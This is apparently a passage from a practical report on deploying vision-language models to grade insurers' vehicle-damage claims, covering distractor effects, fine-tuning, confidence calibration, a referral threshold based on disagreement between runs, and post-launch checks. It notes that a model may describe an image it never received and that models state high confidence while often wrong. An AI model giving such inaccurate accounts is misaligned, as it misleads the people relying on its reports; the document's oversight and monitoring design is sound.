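Every reasoning version lost more than its standard counterpart. But the reasoning versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a buyer raises the reasoning setting on a commercial model. Mundra and colleagues found mixed effects in crowded scenes. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B was better than the standard version at identifying objects' features (44.4% against 39.2%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B was worse at counting across a whole scene (44.2 against 50.4 out of 100).

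Longer reasoning isn't a dependable warning sign either. Bae and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences in the prompt made the reasoning longer and less accurate, but irrelevant objects in the image lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer.

The text of the model's answer is more informative. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. Based on their figures, answers that mentioned the detail were wrong about 61% of the time, compared with 13% for the rest. The insurer could have the model give a one-sentence reason with each grade and send the claim to a person if the reason mentions another vehicle.

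A majority vote over several runs can't correct a mistake that most of them share because, as *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) points out, voting only counts the answers and doesn't check them against the image.

In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), taking the majority answer from three Gemini runs lowered the score on questions about videos from 78.5% for a single call to 77.4%, because the runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way. Three runs also cost three times as much, so the insurer may get more value from using disagreement between runs to decide which claims need human review.

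### Fine-tuning on distractors

Fine-tuning gives a model further training on chosen examples. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,708 questions, each with zero, one, two, four and eight irrelevant images. One version trained only on the correct answers. Another also had a penalty for changing its answer probabilities when irrelevant images appeared:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_N)

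Here p₀ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the answer options with no irrelevant images, and p_N is the set it gives with N irrelevant images. KL measures how much the two sets differ and is zero when they match. The weight λ was 1 in the best version. In the table, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every rotation of the answer options.

| Training | No irrelevant images | Five irrelevant images | Counting benchmark, with irrelevant images |
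|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 51.4% | 64.1% |
| Correct answers only | 72.0% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| With the penalty | 74.8% | 67.0% | 65.8% |

Both versions improved on average, but training on correct answers alone lowered accuracy on the counting benchmark by nearly 8 points. A company that looked only at the average would have missed that drop. The study covers one small model and randomly chosen distractors, so it doesn't show how well the method handles related distractors, such as a wrecked van next to a dented car.

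Training a model on irrelevant letters could also teach it to ignore letters that matter. Zhou and colleagues, whose *MoGround* tests used misleading captions, designed their training to avoid this. When the image contained the answer, they removed the caption half the time, used a true one a quarter of the time and used a false one a quarter of the time. When the caption contained the answer, they always kept it. The insurer would likewise need examples in which the letter matters and examples in which it doesn't. It would also need a supplier that allows fine-tuning, and would probably have to repeat the work for each new model.

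### Stated confidence

If no remedy removes enough errors, the insurer can let the model answer only when it is likely to be right and send the other claims to people. Sending more claims to people lowers the error rate among the claims the model answers only if the signal used to select them is related to the model's mistakes. A model's own statement that it is "95% sure" is a poor signal.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name landmarks, species, products and other things in pictures, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. It grouped the answers by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It also reports a slope, for which 1 is ideal and much lower values indicate overconfidence.

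| Model | Calibration error (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3 | 0.396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 64.8 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 69.0 | 0.252 |

Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was at least 95% for more than 85% of the questions, although its accuracy on the benchmark was only 47.4%. A rule that sent only answers with confidence below 95% to a person for review would have missed most of the model's mistakes.

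These gaps are probably larger than the insurer would see, because the researchers removed questions that all five of their screening models answered correctly, and because naming a rare bird is harder than recognising a dent. The study also comes from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, the model with the lowest calibration error. All five models are now old, and comparable figures for the current leading models don't seem to be public.

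*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident but that OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated. Good calibration on ordinary photos may not carry over to bad ones, though. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) added noise to the part of each image that held the answer, and the models' confidence stayed surprisingly stable as the evidence disappeared.

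Newer work suggests that this is hard to remove through training. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) varied the image description that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before it stated its confidence. The confidence hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before training meant to improve calibration, and in 70% to 79% afterward.

A company can correct confidence scores using its own marked cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested text models and found a calibration error of 16 to 27 points for stated confidence, compared with 3 to 11 points for scores recalibrated from token probabilities. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that such a correction may not hold for a new kind of input. The insurer therefore has to include cluttered and dark photos when it sets its threshold.

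### A referral threshold for the insurer

A person already checks every "replace" grade, so the insurer needs a rule only for the lower grades. A grade that is too low costs £100, the comparison with the garage's estimate misses 25% of these errors, and a check by a person costs £3. If the person catches 90% of the errors, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above:

threshold = 3 / (100 × 0.25 × 0.9) = 13%

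To estimate that chance, the insurer runs each photo three times. It keeps the first grade and uses the other two only to check whether the grades agree. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 claims get a grade below "replace", and 700 of these grades are too low.

| Agreement between runs | Claims | Grades too low | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 6,800 | 340 | 5% |
| Two agree | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
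| None agree | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The last two groups are above 13%, so any claim with a disagreement should go to a person. The next table compares this rule with the alternatives. The saving is the cost of the errors avoided minus the cost of the checks.

| Claims sent to a person | Share left to the model | Error rate among those | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.8% | £0 |
| No two runs agree | 97.5% | 7.4% | £2,100 |
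| Any disagreement | 85% | 5.0% | £4,500 |
| All | 0% | – | −£8,250 |

At 10p per run, the two extra runs cost £1,600, which leaves a saving of £2,900. The rule can't detect the 340 errors on which all three runs agree. The insurer also has to measure the error rates on enough claims. In a test of 500, about 62 would fall in the middle group, and the estimated error rate of 24% for that group would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points, which is only just small enough to show that the true rate is above the threshold.

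### Checks after launch

The system must first confirm that each photo arrived, because a model may describe an image it never received. A program can check that the file opens and compare the number of input tokens the service recorded with the expected number. If a photo should take 3,888 tokens, a request that used only 400 can't have included it at full size. The insurer can also send an hourly test claim without a photo and check that the system passes it to a person.

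The insurer should rerun the paired tests whenever it changes the model version, the prompt, the image size or the page filter. If the supplier allows it, requests should specify a fixed model version so that the model doesn't change without notice. Suppose a new version fails on 18 cluttered photos that the old one graded correctly, and corrects 6 that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur about 1% of the time, so the insurer should keep the old one. Staff should also set aside some pairs that they never use to adjust the prompt, because a prompt may work only on the pairs used to adjust it.

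Tests on stored claims can't show how the system handles new ones. The insurer receives about 770 claims a week (40,000 a year) and can have assessors grade a random sample of 50. They should grade each photo before they see the model's grade, so that it doesn't influence them. The sample has to include claims that the model handled alone, because that is where undetected errors remain.

New kinds of input may appear before the error rate visibly changes. A program can record the size of each photo, the number of vehicles in it, and the length and language of the letter, then compare the weekly figures with those for the 500 archive claims. If customers start sending stills from dashboard cameras, for example, people should grade those claims until the insurer has tested the model on them. A sudden rise in disagreement between runs is another reason to look at recent photos.

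### When to return to the old version

The insurer should decide before launch which results will make it withdraw a new version. Otherwise, staff who have spent months on the change may find reasons to delay withdrawing it.

| Check | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly claim without a photo | The system returns a grade | Stop automatic grading at once |
| Paired tests before release | Significantly more new failures than corrections | Keep the old version |
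| 200 live claims over four weeks | 29 or more wrong grades | Return to the old version |

The figure of 29 comes from Model B's expected error rate of 8.8%, or about 18 wrong grades in 200. A model that still performs at that level would reach 29 wrong grades in fewer than 1% of four-week periods. If the error rate doubled, the count would reach 29 in about nine periods out of ten. A rise from 8.8% to 11% would usually go unnoticed in a single period, so the insurer should also add up the results over six months.

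The insurer can return to the old version only while the supplier still offers it. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before it withdraws a version, with enough time for the insurer to test the replacement. The insurer also needs enough assessors to grade claims by hand for a few days, in case neither version is fit to use.
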